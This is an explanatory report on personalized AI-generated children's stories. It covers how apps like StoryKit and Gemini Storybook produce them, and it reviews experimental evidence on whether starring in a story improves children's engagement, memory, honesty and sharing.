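# The effects of personalized AI stories on children's identity and persuadability

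## What are personalized AI stories, and how are they made?

Personalized AI stories are children's stories that a generative AI system writes, and usually illustrates and narrates, using facts about one child. These facts may be only a first name, or they may include a photograph, a fear of the dark and an account of the child's morning at nursery. An adult normally requests the story, often with a moral in mind, and receives it within minutes. Few experiments have tested these stories on children, so most of the evidence about their effects is indirect and comes from research on printed books, television, robots or adults.

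In July 2026, Meta was testing StoryKit, an iPhone app that creates personalized children's stories. Hall, in *Meta testing StoryKit, an AI iPhone app that creates ‘personalized children’s stories’*, reports that the adult creates or photographs a character, picks a setting such as an enchanted forest or a distant galaxy, and selects a lesson about a value like kindness, courage or empathy. Vivek (2026), in *Suck at bedtime stories?*, adds that the character may be the child or a toy. The app produces a narrated picture book with music, an audiobook, a text for the parent to read aloud, or a PDF to print. The pilot is small. Hall found the app in Mexico's App Store but not in the American one, and Jha (2026), in *Meta tests StoryKit AI App for personalised children’s bedtime stories*, reports that Meta will look at feedback before deciding whether to offer it more widely.

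### From three choices to a finished book

Personalized story products turn a request into a book in much the same way, and several parties make decisions about the story during the process.

The adult supplies the facts, and the child usually chooses nothing at this stage. StoryKit takes a photo or a description, while Google's Gemini app can take almost any file. Google's *Use Gemini to create illustrated storybooks* (2025) suggests asking for a book that explains a parent's career to daughters aged two and four, with the parent's résumé and photo attached. The company also influences the story by designing the form. An app with a field for fears will produce stories about fears, and an app with a menu of lessons narrows what a parent will pick. Some apps leave the moral open. *My Bedtime Story*, for instance, lets parents add their own, according to its App Store listing.

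The company combines these choices with standing instructions, called the "system prompt", and sends both to a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The user normally never sees the system prompt. For a bedtime app, it might set the length, the reading age, the subjects to avoid and the kind of ending, so when a parent taps the single word "courage", the model may receive a page of text. If that page included the line "the hero solves the problem without a grown-up", it would put a view about independence into every story the app makes, and parents would not see the instruction on the screen. Companies also add filters that block unsuitable material, and Jha mentions such filters in StoryKit.

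Then the model writes the story one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from the likely continuations with some randomness, so the same request gives a different story the next night. This step produces most of the story. 9to5Google's *Gemini app can now create custom storybooks, comics, and more* (2025) reprints one of Google's sample requests, for a story that teaches a seven-year-old boy to be kind to his little brother, with an elephant as the hero because the boy loves elephants. The parent chooses the lesson and the animal, and the model fills in what the elephant did to his brother, whether he feels ashamed or merely sorry, whether a parent steps in, and whether he is rewarded for being kind. Much of the moral depends on those details. Even if the parent doesn't ask for a lesson, the model may well include a *default lesson*, a moral or assumption that the user didn't request,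 which can reflect the model's biases.

An image model makes the pictures, but keeping the hero recognizable is difficult. By default, the model draws each page separately, so the hero's hair, clothes and even face can change. In a review reported by Publishers Weekly (2025), the tech journalist Joseph Foley tried Gemini's storybooks and found that characters looked different from scene to scene or disappeared without explanation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Tomale.AI* (2025), a case study of a small British storybook company, describes one remedy, called low-rank adaptation. Engineers train a small set of extra weights on a particular character or style and leave the original model unchanged.

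NC State's *How Parents and Kids Really Feel About AI-Generated Images in Children's Books* (2025) reports that most parents in a study would accept AI images in children's stories if a human wrote the text and if educators, librarians or other experts had reviewed the images. Parents and children worried about mistakes that might encourage unsafe behavior. A typical bedtime app meets neither condition, because a model writes the text and nobody reviews the images except perhaps the parent.

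Whether a parent sees the story's text depends partly on how it is narrated. An adult who reads it aloud sees every sentence and can skip any of them. The audiobook, which Meta suggests for the car, the bath or bedtime, uses a synthetic voice, so the child may hear a story that no adult has seen.

The last step, in some products, is remembering details for later stories. My Bedtime Story keeps a profile for each child in the family. Google's *Catch up on the newest features in August's Gemini Drop* (2025) announced that Gemini can draw on a user's past chats to personalize its answers, but it describes this as a feature of the app in general and does not mention storybooks in connection with it. When a product reuses earlier details, the company decides which to keep, the model selects which to use, and a parent may not know which ones shaped a particular story.

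### Three degrees of personalization

How much of the child goes in varies a great deal. Take an invented girl, Mina, who is five, and a story meant to teach courage. Without any personalization one page might run:

> The girl came to a tunnel. It was dark inside. She took a deep breath and walked in.

*Nominal* personalization puts in the name and gender and leaves the rest alone:

> Mina came to a tunnel. It was dark inside. She took a deep breath and walked in.

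*Biographical* personalization draws on looks, fears, strengths and friends:

> Mina pushed her red glasses up her nose. The tunnel was as dark as the upstairs hallway she only walked down with Grandpa. "You're the best climber in our class," whispered Theo. "You can do a tunnel." Mina took a deep breath and walked in.

*Adaptive* personalization means that the story changes with the child's responses over time. Say that on Monday Mina told the app to skip the tunnel. On Tuesday she hears:

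> The tunnel was still there, but somebody had hung a lantern at the entrance. "Three steps," said Theo. "Yesterday you said no, and you can say no again." Mina took one step. Then she took two more.

A personalized AI story can change over several days, so a lantern that appears early in the week may be gone by Friday. A patient parent could plan that sequence, but in an AI story the model determines how quickly the changes happen, unless the company or the parent has already set the pace.

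A printed book with the child's name inserted is personalized to the nominal degree, or slightly above it. The magazine WIRED describes the "Me Books" of the 1970s and 1980s, whose publisher inserted personal details into one of several prewritten stories, each with a fixed plot and moral. Such a book could not include the hallway or Mina's quarrel at lunch, and its text was the same at every reading. One advantage was that an editor could read the whole catalog before any child did, which is impossible when a story is generated at bedtime.

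Besides printed books, a fair comparison for personalized AI stories is the stories parents make up at bedtime, which have always been adaptive. Stuff (2026), in a column hostile to these products, points out that customized bedtime stories are far older than any company's version. A parent making up a story knows the child, watches the child's face and is responsible for the lesson. With software, a company and a model determine some of what the parent would otherwise choose.

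As their makers describe them, StoryKit and Gemini's storybooks allow biographical personalization. Google Home's Interactive Storytime, a feature for voice-controlled speakers and displays, is partly adaptive. Droid Life gives the example of a request for a story that sends two named children to Jupiter in a pink spaceship. Listeners can then interrupt mid-scene and change the plot, so a child can influence that evening's story. Adapting stories over weeks would also require the stored profiles and chat memory that other products already have.

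### The market, and how families have received it

Create with Alexa, a feature of Amazon's Echo Show displays, was an early tool for making personalized AI stories. Families picked a setting, a main character, a color and a tone from on-screen prompts, and a language model wrote five to ten lines of text, divided into five scenes. A second model chose the backgrounds from a ready-made library. Google followed with Gemini Storybook on August 5, 2025. *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app* (Yawili, 2025) describes a 10-page book with custom art and audio, available in more than 45 languages, that can draw on the user's own photos. Interactive Storytime arrived exactly a year later, according to Android Authority's *Google Home kicks off August with big app updates* (2026).

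Besides the large companies, photo-to-book services such as Imagitime, StoryWonderBook and Childbook.ai generate books from a customer's pictures and details of a real child, and can also print them. WIRED found one plan at $14.99 a month for up to 20 stories and another at $24 a month with credits for 50 books, including one printed copy. In *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?* (Macquarie University, 2026), the digital humanities researcher Daozhi Xu reports that some services offer plot templates and self-publishing tools, and that companies also promote them to schools, for literacy programs and for children with special needs.

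It is hard to say how many families use personalized AI stories. Xu reports that some companies claim to have produced hundreds of thousands of books. By comparison, Australians bought 32.6 million children's books in 2025. The companies' figures also don't show how many children read the books. If 500 customers each used a 50-book allowance every month, they would make 300,000 books in a year, and many of those might never be read twice. Nor do the figures include stories that families make in general-purpose apps like Gemini.

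WIRED reported in July 2026 that grandparents, charmed by the novelty, order or make these books as presents for their grandchildren, and that the parents are often appalled. One parent had firmly told their mother not to put family photos or identifying details into AI tools, but she kept making stories based on her time with the child, using the family's first names. According to Creative Bloq's summary of the complaint, parents dislike learning that their children's names, experiences and photos have gone into tools with unclear data policies. Imagitime told WIRED that it does not use customers' data to train AI and that human writers and illustrators do part of the editing.

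The children in the report were mostly unmoved. A father in the Midwest said his children, aged seven and three, sat through their wordy personalized books once and then asked for *Little Blue Truck*, a best-selling picture book. Brandon Kirkman, an artist in Chicago, said a book about his daughters' outings with their grandparents could not compete with the books they already liked. A Los Angeles father received two Mother's Day stories that were identical except for which of his children appeared in them, the same method Me Books used with older technology. Xu told the magazine that children love a book because the story is interesting, and that AI-made books often lack humor, memorable characters and dramatic tension.

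The WIRED anecdotes come from a handful of families, some of whom objected to AI before they opened the book, and satisfied customers have little reason to post on an anti-AI forum. One satisfied user, a grandfather who writes psychology books, says in AARP's *How Using Artificial Intelligence Brought Me Closer to My Grandchildren* that his own stories bored his grandsons until he turned to AI for help. Still, the WIRED anecdotes involve real children and real AI-made books, which most of the research does not. They suggest that including a child's name and face does not make a dull story interesting. Testing whether it improves a good story requires experiments.

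### What researchers measure

People tend to remember material better when they can link it to themselves, which psychologists call the *self-reference effect*. Because of it, Mina might remember more about her tunnel than about the nameless girl's. A *moral story* is meant to teach a rule of conduct or a virtue. Its main test is *transfer*, which means applying the lesson to a new situation in real life, such as the upstairs hallway in Mina's case.

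*Identity* is a child's sense of what she is like, what she is good at and where she belongs. *Narrative identity* is the account people build of who they are from the remembered events of their lives. If Mina starts telling people that she used to be scared of the dark and then got brave, she is building her narrative identity, and it would matter whether the event she has in mind happened in the hallway or only in the story's tunnel.

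*Persuadability* is how readily a person's beliefs, wishes or behavior change in response to a message. It depends in part on *persuasion knowledge*, the understanding that someone means a message to influence you and how they do it. It also depends on *narrative transportation*, or absorption in a story, which tends to reduce arguing with the story's message. For example, a listener who wants to know what is in a tunnel may not question whether the character was wise to go in. A *parasocial relationship*, a lasting emotional bond with a character or media figure who does not return it as a person would, may also make someone easier to persuade. A talking toy could inspire such a bond as easily as a television puppet could.

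None of these amounts to *value shaping*, a lasting influence on what a person cares about or thinks is right. If Mina shares her crayons the morning after a story about sharing, her behavior has changed once. Someone would have to observe her again much later to show that her values have changed.

Most of the studies report an *effect size*, written *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far scores typically lie from their average. Suppose that children who heard a story about sharing give away 5 stickers on average, children who heard a different story give away 4, and the standard deviation is 2. Then *d* = (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of the first group give more than the average child in the second, compared with 50 percent if the story made no difference.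 At *d* = 0.2, the figure is 58 percent. An effect that small is very hard to see in any one child, and a simple two-group experiment needs about 400 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

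## Do children like and remember a story more when they are in it?

Children generally respond more warmly to a story when they are in it, and in some experiments they also remember more. Much of the benefit may come from simple details such as the child's name, but researchers have barely compared different amounts of personalization. Their experiments with children also mostly used memory games, school exercises and books made from templates, not AI-made stories.

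### Three explanations of the self-reference effect

The idea that personalized stories help memory is based on the self-reference effect. To demonstrate it, psychologists usually ask adults whether some adjectives describe them and whether others describe someone else, such as a celebrity. In a later test, the adults remember more of the adjectives from the questions about themselves.

There are three main explanations, and more than one may be right. *Mine, Mine, Mine* (Axelsson, Dawson and colleagues, 2018) describes two that depend on how much people know about themselves. The first is richer encoding, or "elaboration". If Mina hears about a dark tunnel and thinks of her upstairs hallway, the hallway can later remind her of the tunnel. The second is organization. Mina groups the tunnel with other things that scare her, and thinking of that group helps her recall the tunnel. The third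 explanation, attention, requires much less self-knowledge. A child's own name or face catches her attention, so she takes in more of whatever appears beside it.

If personalization helps mainly by increasing attention, a name and a picture should provide most of the benefit, and a printed book could do this as well as an AI story app. If it helps more through elaboration or organization, details like the hallway and Grandpa should help further, because they connect the story to more of what Mina already knows.

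The evidence favors attention as the reason young children better remember things linked to themselves. *The self-reference effect on memory in early childhood* (Cunningham, Brebner and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments with children aged four to six. In the first, 53 children saw 24 everyday objects beside a photo of their own face and 24 beside another child's, and judged whether the child in the photo would like each object. They later recognized more of the objects shown with their own face. The second experiment, with 55 children, added a five-minute gap and also tested whether they remembered whose face had appeared with each object. They again did better on objects shown with their own face. In the third, 56 children only had to say whether the object was on the left or the right of the screen. The advantage was about as large as in the second experiment, even though the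 task didn't require them to think about themselves.

People also seem to remember words shown with their own name better than words shown with another familiar name. In *The self-specificity of the incidental self-reference effect*, Kim and Philipps (2026) showed 122 university students words above or below their own name, their best friend's name or a stranger's name. The students rated their own name and their friend's as about equally familiar, but they remembered the most words shown with their own name, followed by their friend's and then the stranger's. If the same is true of children, including Theo in Mina's story would help her remember it, though less than including Mina. Kim and Philipps also cite research suggesting that children under about eight remember no more when they think about themselves than when they just see their own name or face. Biographical details may therefore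 add little to how well younger children, the usual audience for bedtime stories, remember a story.

### When the effect begins and how long it lasts

The effect seems to begin in the second year of life. *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* (Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) tested 73 infants of about 18 months. The researchers showed each infant a series of objects, placing some in a box for the infant and others in a box for a puppet. They then used eye tracking to see whether the infant could tell each object from a slightly altered version. They also put a colored mark on the infant's face and watched whether the infant noticed it in a mirror, a standard test of self-recognition.

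The infants who didn't recognize themselves remembered only the puppet's objects. Those who did tended to remember their own, but the evidence for this was weak. The evidence was stronger in a second experiment with 82 children aged 20 to 40 months, who remembered their own objects and showed no sign of remembering the others. Putting a one-year-old in a book may therefore not help the child remember it.

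Results for preschoolers vary with the task. Cunningham and colleagues review one earlier study that found the effect at age five but not at four, and another that found it at three and a half.

It is less clear whether the advantage lasts until the next morning. Axelsson and colleagues taught 23 three-year-olds the names of four unfamiliar objects, telling them that two of the objects were theirs and two belonged to a teddy bear. Right afterward, the children remembered the names of their own objects better. Four hours later, and again the next morning, they still remembered both sets of names better than chance, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. With so few children and only two names in each set, the researchers could easily have missed a small lasting advantage.

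An advantage did last for days in a spelling experiment with older children. In *Selfish learning*, Turk, Gillespie-Smith and colleagues (2015) first asked 47 children aged seven to nine to learn the names of four aliens by copying them and writing a sentence about each. Half the children put themselves in the sentences, and the other half put in a fifth alien. In a test soon afterward, the children who had written about themselves spelled 77 percent of the names correctly, compared with 59 percent for the others. Each child wrote only one kind of sentence, so the gain can't have come from neglecting the other kind, as it could in experiments where each child sees both their own face and another child's.

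Turk and colleagues then gave 32 other children real words from their school spelling lists to use in sentences. The children began their sentences with "I" one week and with "Harry", for Harry Potter, the other week. Four days later, they spelled 84 percent of the "I" words correctly and 74 percent of the "Harry" words. But these children made up their own sentences, which is more work than listening to a story. An app that asks Mina what she does in the tunnel is closer to the spelling exercise than one that only reads to her.

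### Experiments with personalized books

Natalia Kucirkova, who studies children's reading, has led several experiments on personalized books. *Personalised print books and family literacy outcomes* (Picton, 2017) reviews two from 2014. In one, 18 preschoolers learned new words better from the personalized sections of a printed book than from its other sections. In the other, a researcher read personalized and ordinary books to 35 children with an average age of about three. The children talked more, and for longer, during the personalized books.

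BookTrust's *Research Digest* (2014) reports that most of this extra talk was about the children themselves, and concludes that an adult needs to support and extend it. A parent who hears "That's me!" can ask how the other character feels, while an audiobook read by a synthetic voice continues without responding.

The gain in word learning did not reappear in a study of digital books. Kucirkova, Gattis and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical investigation of parent-child shared reading of digital personalized books*, asked 26 mothers to read a digital book three times with their three- or four-year-olds. Some pages included the child's name, photo, favorite toy or favorite food, and others were about strangers. The personalized pages contained four difficult words, such as "copious", and the generic pages contained four others, such as "ascending". Neither the number of words the children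 learned nor the amount of talk differed between the two kinds of page.

But the children learned almost nothing from either kind of page. For each word, they had to pick the right picture from a set of four, so guessing would give an average of one correct answer out of four words. They averaged 1.11 for the personalized pages and 0.76 for the generic ones. The words may have been too hard, in which case we can't tell from the experiment whether personalization works on a screen.

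There is some evidence that being in a story can make children, at least older ones, like and remember it more. In a 1996 experiment that Picton describes, Cordova and Lepper gave 72 elementary school students educational computer activities. Some versions included details such as the student's birthday, friends' names and favorite foods. Students who used these versions showed larger gains in motivation and learning than those who used generic ones.

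In Scientific American's *The Educational Power—and the Limits—of Personalized Children’s Books*, Kucirkova describes an experiment by Kruse and colleagues in which children retold personalized stories in more detail but did no better with the moral. Kucirkova cautions that there are too few studies to be sure what effects personalized books have.

In a larger trial, families kept the books. Mendive, Placencio-Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of a Personalized Book Giveaway Intervention in Low-SES Households*, randomly assigned 198 low-income families in Chile, with children aged about 33 months, to receive a personalized book, an ordinary book or neither. After two weeks of repeated reading, parents in the personalized group were the most likely to report that their child had a favorite book. Their children also talked more during reading than those with the ordinary book and showed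 more enjoyment on some measures, but the children with the ordinary book scored higher on general interest in books. The trial used only one personalized book, so its particular story may have caused some of these differences.

Companies that sell personalized books describe the evidence more confidently. Librio's *Scientific study proves* reports that researchers read a book about starting school to 71 children in 19 Swiss kindergartens, using a personalized version for half of them. According to Librio, the children who heard the personalized version paid more attention and remembered the story better. Librio's only source is an unpublished master's thesis from the University of Bern by Patricia Brüniger, whom it calls "our wonderful Mrs. Owl". The result is plausible but hard to check, and Brüniger appears to have a connection to the company.

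Librio also has a link to Picton's review, which was published by the National Literacy Trust, a British charity. In *Our new research review shows personalised print books could boost children's early literacy skills*, the charity announced a partnership in which Librio would give it £1 for every book Librio sold in the UK.

### Does more detail make a story more appealing?

Most of these experiments compared a personalized story with an ordinary one, so they can't show how much personalization is useful. Aschieri, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) compared four degrees of personalization in *Effect of Personalization in Children's Fables*. The participants were 222 Italian schoolchildren aged nine and ten, not patients, although the team studies how psychologists can use stories to explain assessment results to children. The children first answered questions about things like their looks,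 fears and strengths, and the people they admired.

About a week later, each child read one of four versions of a fable, chosen at random. In every version, a child has to face a great fear in front of other children, meets an admired figure who encourages the child to use a personal strength, and finds that the others react with curiosity and acceptance. Right after reading, the children answered questions about their emotional engagement, such as whether they liked the fable and wanted to keep it.

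| Version | What it included about the child | Average engagement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personalized | Nothing | 29.56 (7.80) |
| Minimal | Name, gender and age | 34.78 (5.33) |
| Moderate | The same, plus looks, a fear and a strength | 34.78 (4.70) |
| Full | The same, plus the child's peers and an admired helper | 33.71 (6.10) |

All three personalized versions engaged the children more than the non-personalized one, and the added details made no significant difference. Personalization also did not change how easy or how long the children found the fable.

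The paper's statistics contain several errors or gaps. It gives the effect of personalization as *d* = 0.41. But the three personalized groups together averaged 34.24, 4.68 points above the non-personalized group, and the combined standard deviation is about 6.0, which makes *d* about 0.78, nearly twice as large. The published *F* value for the test comparing all four groups is 227.32, but the effect size printed beside it implies about 6. The engagement score came from four questions worth up to five points each, so no average should exceed 20, and the paper doesn't explain how the averages reached the thirties. It also doesn't explain why the main analysis includes only 170 of the 222 children. The researchers have posted the data online, so others can recalculate the results.

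The main finding probably holds despite these problems, because the paper's test of personalized against non-personalized fables matches the printed averages. But the non-personalized fable didn't even give the hero's gender, so children may have preferred the other versions partly because the hero was identified as a boy or girl. A fable about some other named child would have tested this.

The finding that extra detail adds nothing is less certain. If the three personalized groups were equal in size, each had about 44 children, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of about *d* = 0.6 but not a much smaller one. Still, the full version scored slightly lower than the other two, so there is no sign of a benefit that a larger experiment might confirm.

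Early research on AI-written stories also suggests that people like personalized stories more, but it has only tested adults. In *MIRRORSTORIES*, Yunusov, Sidat and Emami (2024) used three language models to write 1,500 short stories that included a character's name, age, gender, ethnicity and interests. They then asked 26 students to compare a story personalized for them with an Aesop's fable and a generic AI story. The personalized stories averaged 4.22 out of 5, against 3.37 for the generic ones. However, one of the four qualities the students rated was how personal the story felt, which favors personalized stories almost by definition. The researchers did not test the students' memory of the stories or try versions personalized with only a name.

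### Stories that adapt over weeks

There is no good evidence so far that detailed, or "hyper", personalization makes children like a story more than adding their name, gender and age does. Researchers appear not to have made the same comparison for memory. They have tested whether linking material to a child helps the child remember it, but not whether children remember a story better when it includes Grandpa and the hallway than when it only uses the name "Mina".

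The existing evidence applies even less to adaptive stories, because no published experiment appears to have given them to children over several weeks and measured what the children liked or remembered. Hearing her name might excite Mina on the first night and bore her by the twentieth, as the personalized books in WIRED's report bored some children after one reading. But an app could change the plot if it detected that she was bored.

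Kucirkova's team and the Chilean families read the same book several times, and young children often need to hear a new word more than once to learn it. An app that writes a new story every night may lose the benefit of repetition unless it reuses words and events or the child asks for an old story again.

Researchers could test this by giving families a month of stories with an unrelated hero, with the child's name only, with biographical details, or with details and a plot that adapt to the child. They could count how often the children asked for another story and test their memory of each story several days later. The same model should write all the stories, and parents should rate their quality without knowing which group they are in. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a better plot for a benefit of personalization.

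## Do children act on a story's moral, and does starring in it help?

Children sometimes act on a story's moral in the minutes after hearing it, but there is no good evidence that they do so more when they are the hero. Only one published experiment appears to have tested this directly. It found no benefit, although it was too small to rule one out.

Companies that sell personalized stories are more confident. *Teaching Values Through AI Stories*, an article by the story-app maker StoryBee, tells parents, "When your child sees themselves as the hero, lessons stick." It supports this with an unnamed study in which children who read stories became kinder or more helpful than children who read factual texts about values. Even if StoryBee describes the study correctly, a comparison of stories with factual texts doesn't show that making the child the hero helps.

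A lesson "sticks" if the child understands it, acts on it in a new situation and still acts on it later. Most experiments have tested only whether children act on the lesson, usually within minutes of hearing the story.

### How researchers test honesty and generosity

Most children can say that lying is wrong, so researchers give them a reason to lie and watch what they do. The usual method is a guessing game. A child sits facing away from a table and guesses which toy is on it from its sound, such as a quack for a duck. The experimenter then puts out a toy with a sound that gives no clue, tells the child not to peek and leaves the room for a minute.

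Most young children peek, and a hidden camera records it. The experimenter comes back, covers the toy, reads the child a story and asks, "Did you peek?" Because the story comes after the peeking, it can only affect whether the child confesses.

Researchers often test generosity with stickers. In one version, from *The effectiveness of social-themed picture book reading in promoting children's prosocial behavior* (2025), a child picks seven favorite stickers as a reward. The experimenter explains that there aren't enough for the children at another kindergarten, then turns away while the child puts any stickers they want to share in an envelope. Some researchers run the test before and after a story to see whether the child gives more the second time.

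Both tests measure real behavior, and children who share have to give something up. But each child interacts with a friendly stranger for only a few minutes, and confessing to a stranger may be easier than confessing to a parent.

### Rewarded honesty and punished lies

In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Lee, Talwar and colleagues played the peeking game with 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child heard one of four stories. In "Pinocchio", lying makes the puppet's nose grow, and in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a wolf eats the boy after his lies have made everyone stop trusting him. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", George admits to cutting down the tree and his father praises him for telling the truth. "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying, was the control.

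Of the 198 children who peeked, those who heard the George Washington story confessed significantly more often than those who heard the control story. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues describe the George Washington group as "more than three times less likely to lie", but that figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. Lying fell by about 18 percent, which they call modest.

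The researchers then gave 60 other children a version in which George lies, and his father finds out, takes away his ax and says he is disappointed. This version did not significantly increase confessions, which suggests that the praise in the original version was why it had increased them. However, the experimenter had also asked the children in the first experiment whether lying was OK and told them to be like George, and those instructions may have contributed to the increase. The paper mentions no change to the instructions for the second version, so the experimenter may have told children to be like a boy who had just lied.

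In *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) left out the instruction to copy the hero. They tested 108 kindergartners aged five and six, using stories about Chinese historical figures. In one, Guo Moruo confesses to picking flowers and his uncle praises his honesty. In another, Sima Guang falsely claims to have found a way to peel walnuts and his father punishes him. The control story is about a man who gets up early to practice with his sword.

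All the children had peeked. Thirteen of 36 confessed after the story about praise, five of 36 after the story about punishment and three of 36 after the control. The difference between praise and punishment was statistically significant, so this experiment is more direct evidence than the Canadian one that stories about rewarded honesty work better. Still, nearly two-thirds of the children who heard the praise story about Guo Moruo lied. In a second experiment, the experimenter added that she would be happy if the child told the truth, but the confession rate after the same story barely changed, at 37 percent.

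The effect may extend to older children. Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, tested 160 Chinese children aged seven to eleven with the George Washington story. The experimenter again told the children to be like Washington.

| Experiment | Ages | Children counted | Honest after rewarded honesty | Honest after an unrelated story |
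|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 3–7 | Those who peeked | About 50% | About 30% |
| Sai and colleagues | 5–6 | Those who peeked | 36.1% | 8.3% |
| Liang and colleagues | 7–11 | All | 79.2% | 42.6% |

The Canadian percentages in the table are approximate and come from Sai and colleagues' summary of that experiment. The figures for the older children look much better partly because Liang and colleagues also counted children as honest if they had never peeked. Those children had nothing to confess and had resisted the temptation before they heard any story, so a group that happened to include more of them would look more honest whatever story it heard. Nearly all the 11-year-olds were honest after any story, which left little room for improvement.

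Liang and colleagues also report that stories about punished lying had no significant effect, but their figures for "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" are inconsistent. After hearing a version of the George Washington story in which a lie is punished, 60 percent of the children were honest, compared with 42.6 percent in the control group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so stories about punishment may help a little.

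Stories about rewarded honesty don't always work either. Sai and colleagues describe a Romanian experiment in which such stories didn't work for children aged three to six, and one from Singapore in which they helped three- and four-year-olds but not five- and six-year-olds. Sai's team suggests that the stories may have failed because their heroes were animals or an imaginary prince. In Singapore, many of the older children in the control group also confessed, which made a benefit harder to detect.

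Praise may work better than punishment because a child who has just peeked has to decide whether it is safe to admit it. Hearing that George's father was pleased makes confession seem safer, while hearing that he was angry may remind the child what adults do to children who misbehave. If so, children may learn more from the story about how an adult will react than about the value of honesty.

This explanation would not apply to sharing, where the child has nothing to hide. The 2025 picture-book study cites an experiment in which children shared more candy after either a story about a child rewarded for sharing or one about a child who suffered for refusing. In another experiment it cites, the most effective story was about a character who felt guilty for not sharing. The evidence that stories about rewarded virtue work better is therefore strongest for confessing, and the advantage may not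 hold for every moral.

StoryBee advises parents to ask for a hero who faces a challenge, shows a value and gets a good result, which fits the evidence on confession quite well. In its example for honesty, the child breaks Grandma's vase and tells her, and Grandma hugs the child. This resembles the George Washington story and might work for the same reason, whether or not the hero has the child's name.

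But a personalized version also implies how a real person will react. If Mina breaks a vase and her grandmother shouts at her when she confesses, Mina learns that the story was wrong about her grandmother. Her experience can't contradict the George Washington story in the same way, because she will never meet his father.

### Human and animal heroes

Children may learn more from a hero who resembles them. Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2018), in *Do storybooks with anthropomorphized animal characters promote prosocial behaviors in young children?*, read preschoolers a story about sharing with either human characters or animals that behaved like people. A third group heard a book about seeds, and there were 96 children aged four to six in all (Blad, 2017, *Character Education*). Each child chose ten stickers and had chances to share them.

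Children who heard the sharing story with human characters gave away more stickers afterward than before. Those who heard the one with animal characters gave away fewer, as did those who heard about seeds. The two sharing stories had the same plot, so whether the moral had any effect seems to have depended on the characters.

*Moral Comprehension of Picture Books*, a student thesis (Bos, 2021), describes a similar result from 2009, in which children were less likely to apply the solution to a social problem when they had heard it in a story about animals. Bos suggests that young children see the animals only as animals and don't realize that the lesson also applies to people. A parent who makes a favorite toy the hero in StoryKit, or asks Gemini for a story about a kind elephant, may therefore get one that the child enjoys more and learns less from.

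These results offer the best indirect argument for personalized stories. If a human hero works better because the child feels similar to the hero, the best hero should be the child. But a human hero may work better only because it makes the story realistic. In that case, giving the hero the child's name would add nothing, because a story about an ordinary girl called Anna is already realistic.

### The direct test

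Kruse, Faller and Read (2020), in *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, tested whether naming the hero after the child makes the child more likely to act on the story's moral. They read each preschooler one of three stories: a story about sharing with a hero named after the child, a story about sharing with a hero who wasn't, or a control story about something else. The personalization was nominal, the lowest of the three degrees.

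The children did the sticker test before and after the reading. They also retold the story and answered open-ended questions about it, which showed whether they had understood the moral. The researchers judged how similar the children felt to the hero by how often they mentioned themselves in the retelling. They also measured how much the children talked during the reading.

The personalized story led to no better understanding and no more sharing than the other two. Children retold both stories about sharing, personalized or not, in more detail than the control story, so the more detailed retellings that Kucirkova mentions in Scientific American were not a benefit of using the child's name.

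The experiment was tiny. *How the Type and Context of Children's Storybook Reading Relate to Select Empathy Skills* (Ciesielska, Kucirkova and Thomson, 2025) lists its sample as 38 children with an average age of four years and eight months. If the groups were equal, each had about 13 children. A simple comparison of two groups that small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about *d* = 1.1, which would be an enormous effect for a change of name.

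Ciesielska and colleagues also combined 12 studies of storybooks and prosocial behavior, such as helping and sharing. The average effect was *d* = 0.69, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 1.26, and results varied greatly between studies. Even if the story about sharing had an effect of 0.69, a comparison of two groups of 13 children would detect it only about 40 percent of the time. Personalization would probably add less than the story itself does. If it added *d* = 0.3, the same comparison would detect it about 11 percent of the time, and researchers would need roughly 175 children in each group for a good chance of finding it. Testing each child's sharing beforehand makes the experiment somewhat more sensitive, but not enough to make up for so few children.

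The personalized story also didn't increase sharing compared with a story that wasn't about sharing. Either the moral had little effect on these children or the experiment was too small to detect it, so it is hard to tell whether personalization would have made that effect stronger.

Personalizing a story with more than a child's name might make its lesson easier to apply. For example, an AI story could include a child's own crayons and the friend she refuses to lend them to. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps. In Aschieri and colleagues' experiment with fables, children didn't like stories with such details any more than stories personalized only with their name, gender and age.

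The children also heard the story only once, whereas families often reread a book many times. Repetition might help, but the single reading doesn't fully explain why the personalized story failed. One reading of the George Washington story increased confessions, and one reading of Larsen and colleagues' story with human characters increased sharing.

Kruse and colleagues' result is weak evidence against a large benefit from using the child's name, and almost no evidence for or against a small one. It also doesn't support the claim that lessons stick when the child is the hero, and StoryBee's article gives no experimental evidence for that claim.

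### Why lessons are hard to transfer

Suppose Mina hears a story in which she shares her crayons with Theo. The next day, she has the only spade in the sandbox, and another boy wants it. To apply the lesson, she must understand that the story was about sharing, not crayons, notice that the boy is in the same position as Theo, and be willing to give up the spade. Adults find the connection so obvious that they may not realize a child has missed it.

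In a 2008 study, communication researcher Marie-Louise Mares and her co-author, Acosta, had kindergartners watch a 10-minute episode of the television show *Clifford the Big Red Dog*, according to the University of Wisconsin's *On Kids’ TV, Get With the Program*. In the episode, Clifford and his friends meet a three-legged dog and worry that he might make them sick. He tells them he just wants to be friends, and they accept him.

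A television episode with dog characters was meant to teach tolerance, but Bos reports that many children gave plot details when asked for the lesson. Utne Reader's *Mixed Messages in Children's Television Programming* quotes one child's answer: "You should be careful . . . not to get sick, not to get germs." That was a reasonable conclusion from what the dogs said for much of the episode, though it was close to the opposite of the intended lesson.

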